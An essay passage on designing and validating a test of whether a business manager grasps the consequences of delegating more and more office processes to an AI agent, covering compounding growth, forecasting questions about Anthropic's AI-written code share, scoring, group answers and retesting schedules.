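Some companies' use of AI has grown much faster than 15 percent a month. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, doubling about every month. This figure doesn't measure how many processes the company could no longer run without Claude.

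The examiner can find out whether Ruth's prediction affects her decisions by asking her to set a limit. Suppose she says that the company could never spare more than 100 staff-days to take everything back, which allows 50 processes. The company will pass 50 in the twelfth month, but if Ruth assumes straight-line growth, she will expect that to happen in the twenty-seventh. She might then schedule a review after two years, thinking that was early enough, and it would come a year too late.

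The examiner should also ask what would happen if growth slowed, since people are especially bad at judging that. If growth were 7.5 percent a month instead of 15, the company would have about 57 processes after two years, and restoring them would take 114 staff-days. Halving the growth rate removes four-fifths of the work. Someone who assumed linear growth would expect it to remove about two-fifths, and might decide that slowing down wasn't worth the trouble.

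Like the department-store problem, this one involves a stock and a flow. Three people can restore 30 processes a month. By month 22, the company has handed about 216 processes to the agent and will hand over another 32 the following month. From then on, it can't catch up unless it also slows or stops handing over new work. Ruth could calculate the figure of 286 correctly and still not notice this.

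Ruth might also reject the premise. If the company has only 150 office processes, the growth must stop by the twentieth month, and "150, which is all of them" is a better answer than 286. The question should therefore begin with "suppose", and the examiner should separately ask how likely she thinks the growth is to continue. The figure of two staff-days per process is also an assumption, and it could rise as people forget the work or leave. At five days each, the 286 processes would take 1,430 days. The figure could also fall if Ruth were willing to move the work to another company's agent instead of back to her staff. That would free her from one supplier without making her less dependent on AI, so the examiner should ask whether by taking the work back she means leaving the supplier or relying less on AI.

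### A forecast with a public record

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives two figures that would make a good practice question. Claude wrote a low-single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. What percentage would someone who knew only these figures predict for September 2026?

The obvious ways to extrapolate from 3 percent at the start and 80 percent in May give impossible answers for September. A straight line gives just over 100 percent, and growth at a constant monthly rate gives about 190 percent. A sensible forecaster expects the share to level off, because it can't exceed 100 percent. If the ratio of Claude's code to everyone else's keeps growing at its earlier rate, the answer is about 94 percent. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing gives "more than 90 per cent". That is a single result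 and only a lower bound, so it can't prove the method right. The question is still a useful companion to the one about Ruth's processes, because people who have merely learned to answer "exponential" will get it wrong.

A real test needs a question whose answer nobody knows yet. An examiner could ask, "How likely is it that Anthropic will report a share of at least 95 percent for any month before July 2027?" The answer can be graded with the Brier score, under which people get the best expected result by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30, which is worse, if she claims to be certain.

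Deciding what counts as "yes" is hard. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a "contribution" to the code, which could mean a line, an edit or a set of changes. *When AI builds itself* counted merged code, which may be a different measure. Anthropic also acknowledges that no outside party has verified several of its operating figures. Another report of "more than 90 percent" wouldn't settle a question about 95 percent. The examiner would have to write down in advance which documents count, which measure they must use, and that the question is void if no suitable figure appears.

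The percentage is also weak evidence of whether Anthropic could do without Claude. According to Business Standard, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people wrote even a tenth of that themselves, each would be writing over four times as much as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all the code. That seems unlikely, so the figures may not mean what they appear to mean. Either way, they don't measure whether the engineers have lost any skill.

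Ruth doesn't need to know any of this to run her clinics' office. The Anthropic question suits people who make decisions about AI development, and it lets researchers compare people from different organisations on the same event. Questions about her own company would be much more relevant to Ruth. She could forecast, for example, how many processes the agent will run on 1 July and how many staff-days the next rehearsal will take.

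### Letting people look things up

Ruth should have the delegation policy, the agent's settings and a calculator in front of her for most of the test. She would have them at work, and a wrong answer then can't simply mean that she forgot something, as in the American mortgage study. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* applies a similar idea to patients, comparing them with healthy people and examining whether assistive information helps them.

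If Ruth can consult the policy during the test, the recognition questions reveal almost nothing about her understanding, because she can look up each statement. They measure whether she can find information in the policy, which is useful to know, but the examiner shouldn't call it grasp.

A few facts are worth testing from memory. If the agent starts paying the same bill repeatedly, Ruth needs to know how to stop it without looking it up. The examiner could first ask her ten short questions without documents, then hand over the documents and let her correct her answers. Facts she gets right only the second time are ones she can find but doesn't remember.

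### Why one total would mislead

Suppose Ruth and Sam, who manages a similar company, both take the test.

| Part | Marks available | Ruth | Sam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts, from memory | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Explanation | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Prediction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Own case against a similar one | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Taking the task back | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 16 | 16 |

Sam and Ruth have the same total, but Sam's problem is much easier to fix because he can look up the facts he has forgotten. Ruth doesn't realise there is anything to look up. The examiner should report the five scores without a total.

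For deciding whether Ruth may sign the next contract, Verí suggests requiring a minimum score on each part that matters for the decision, so that strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. Verí notes that nobody has compared such rules with a simple total. Each added minimum also gives a competent person another chance to fail. If Sam had a 90 percent chance of meeting each of five independent minimums, he would have only a 59 percent chance of meeting all five. A low score should probably lead to a conversation and a second attempt with new questions, rather than an immediate ban.

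### Finding out whether the test works

A validation study could start with three groups of managers: those who have had to take work back from an agent, those who use agents every day but have never had to, and those who have only read the documents. Everyone should get the same definition of an agent at the start, as in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues. If the test measures grasp, the managers who have taken work back should do better on prediction and planning than others who read and calculate equally well. If they don't, the test might only be measuring schooling.

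This comparison isn't enough, because people who have been through a failure may just be gloomier. An experiment could randomly assign half of the daily users to rehearse one process without the agent, while the other half spend the same time reading the policy. The rehearsal should improve the first group's plans for other processes more than their knowledge of the mandate. If it improved only their plans for the process they rehearsed, they would have learned only a routine.

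Researchers should also give the managers an ordinary test of AI knowledge, such as AICOS-S, a 12-question test that Verí describes. If scores on the two tests matched almost perfectly, the new test would be unnecessary. The scores may differ, because Verí reports that in a US Navy robotics training programme, researchers learned more about people's applied knowledge from a task that imitated the job than from general tests.

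The study then has to follow what people do. Verí recommends recording how they use an agent in a safe environment and examining samples of their work after 30 and 60 days. That is long enough to see whether they check the agent's reports, but too short to test whether they anticipated compounding. After two months, Ruth's ten processes will have become 13, which is also what a linear forecast gives. After a year there will be 54, while the linear forecast gives 28, so researchers would have to wait about that long to tell a good prediction from a bad one.

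Researchers shouldn't count it against a principal if she delegates more, because she may understand exactly where things are heading and decide that the savings are worth it. A better outcome to measure is surprise, the gap between what she predicted and what happened. Researchers would record how many processes the agent runs, how long each rehearsal takes, and whether the company passed its own limit without anyone noticing. A randomly chosen group of companies should skip the test and provide only these records, since taking the test may change how people delegate.

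By the standard formula, the study would need about 85 companies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between test scores and later surprises, and about 194 if the true correlation is 0.2. Each company counts once, however many of its managers take the test.

### Who answers for an organisation

So far Ruth has answered for the whole company, but an organisation's understanding can be spread across several people. The owner may have signed the contract, an IT contractor may know what the agent can reach, and the bookkeeper may be the only person who could do the invoices by hand. Each might score badly alone even though the company as a whole is well prepared.

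Individual answers can also make a company seem to have more control over an agent than it does. Suppose the examiner asks five people at the company to name someone who can switch the agent off, and each confidently names one of the other four. All five sound well informed, but the company may have nobody who can do it.

A fair test would therefore have two rounds. In the first, each person answers alone, mostly about their own role. In the second, they agree on joint answers to the prediction and planning questions. The examiner scores the joint answers and checks whether the group used what its members knew. If the bookkeeper wrote "five days" alone and the group settled on Ruth's two, a member knew the answer but the group didn't use it. Averaging the individual answers would be misleading, because it can produce a figure that nobody in the group believes. If one person says 46 processes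 and another says 286, the average is 166.

Nobody in a large organisation can know everything its agents do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, employees have built tools to monitor the agents. An examiner can ask a director who checks the output, how they choose what to check, and how long a serious mistake would take to reach the director, but can't reasonably demand that the director has read it all.

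Wilmers and colleagues also found that junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. This may reduce the number of people who can do the work without agents, but a test of today's managers wouldn't show whether it does. The company would also need to count how many people could do each task by hand, and recount when somebody leaves.

### When experts disagree

There are no agreed correct answers about the largest effects of delegating to AI, such as the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues predict and Greenblatt doubts. A test that marked either view as correct would measure principals' opinions rather than their grasp of the consequences.

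She can still assess how someone thinks about the question by asking for a probability, the best reason for a higher one, the best reason for a lower one, and something he would expect to see within a year if he were wrong. Even *When AI builds itself* includes a future in which progress stalls because of limits on chips, energy or the models' judgement, although Anthropic thinks this unlikely. A manager who expects a stall isn't ignorant, and he should get full marks if he can say what would change his mind.

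Researchers could also check the test by giving it to experts who are known to disagree about where AI is heading. Both sides should score well. If one side scored badly, the test would be rewarding a particular conclusion about AI's future.

A weakness of this method is that a clever person can give excellent reasons for a forecast that turns out to be badly wrong. Checking forecasts about nearer events, such as the number of processes next July, would identify some of these people within a year. For effects that take decades, the examiner will have only the reasons to judge, and she should say so when she reports the score.

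### If the respondent asks an AI

Ruth could give most of these questions to an AI system and copy out the answers. This may not matter much for the calculation. If she will always have an AI adviser when she makes such decisions, she may only need to know when to ask it.

But her adviser may be the agent she is deciding whether to trust with more work, or another product from the same company. If that company's service fails, she loses both the agent and the adviser just when she needs her plan. A good score with AI help therefore can't substitute for a good score without it.

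Researchers could randomly allow half of the managers to use AI and supervise the rest to make sure they work without it. The difference between the two groups' results would measure how much the AI helps. Afterwards, an examiner could spend ten minutes with each manager, changing a number or a fact and asking how the answer would change. If Ruth submitted "286" but doesn't know whether the answer rises or falls when the growth rate falls, she has passed on somebody else's answer.

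### When the system changes after the test

Any score of a principal's understanding will go out of date as the agent changes. Jenkins and colleagues argue that certifying an agent once is insufficient, because updates and new tools can change how it behaves, and that users' consent can't be static either. Even if Ruth understood an agent that ordered vaccines, she may not understand one that also negotiates the prices.

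Verí recommends basing questions on lasting principles and keeping those about particular products under review. The arithmetic in Ruth's test will stay valid, but the questions about her mandate could be wrong after the next update, so the examiner should rewrite them from the current settings for each test.

A yearly retest would be too slow for a delegation that grows by 15 percent a month, since the number of processes doubles about every five months. A better schedule would repeat the test whenever the number doubles, when the agent gains a new kind of authority, or when someone who could do the work by hand leaves. Ruth would then retake the test at about months 5, 10, 15 and 20. If that is too often, she could hand work over more slowly.

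This schedule only works if the company notices the doubling. Anthropic has similarly warned investors that the data it uses to track its own models' progress arrive late, so it might detect an important acceleration only after it had happened, according to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). Ruth's examiner should therefore also ask her on what date she would find out if the agent took on twice as many processes as usual this month.
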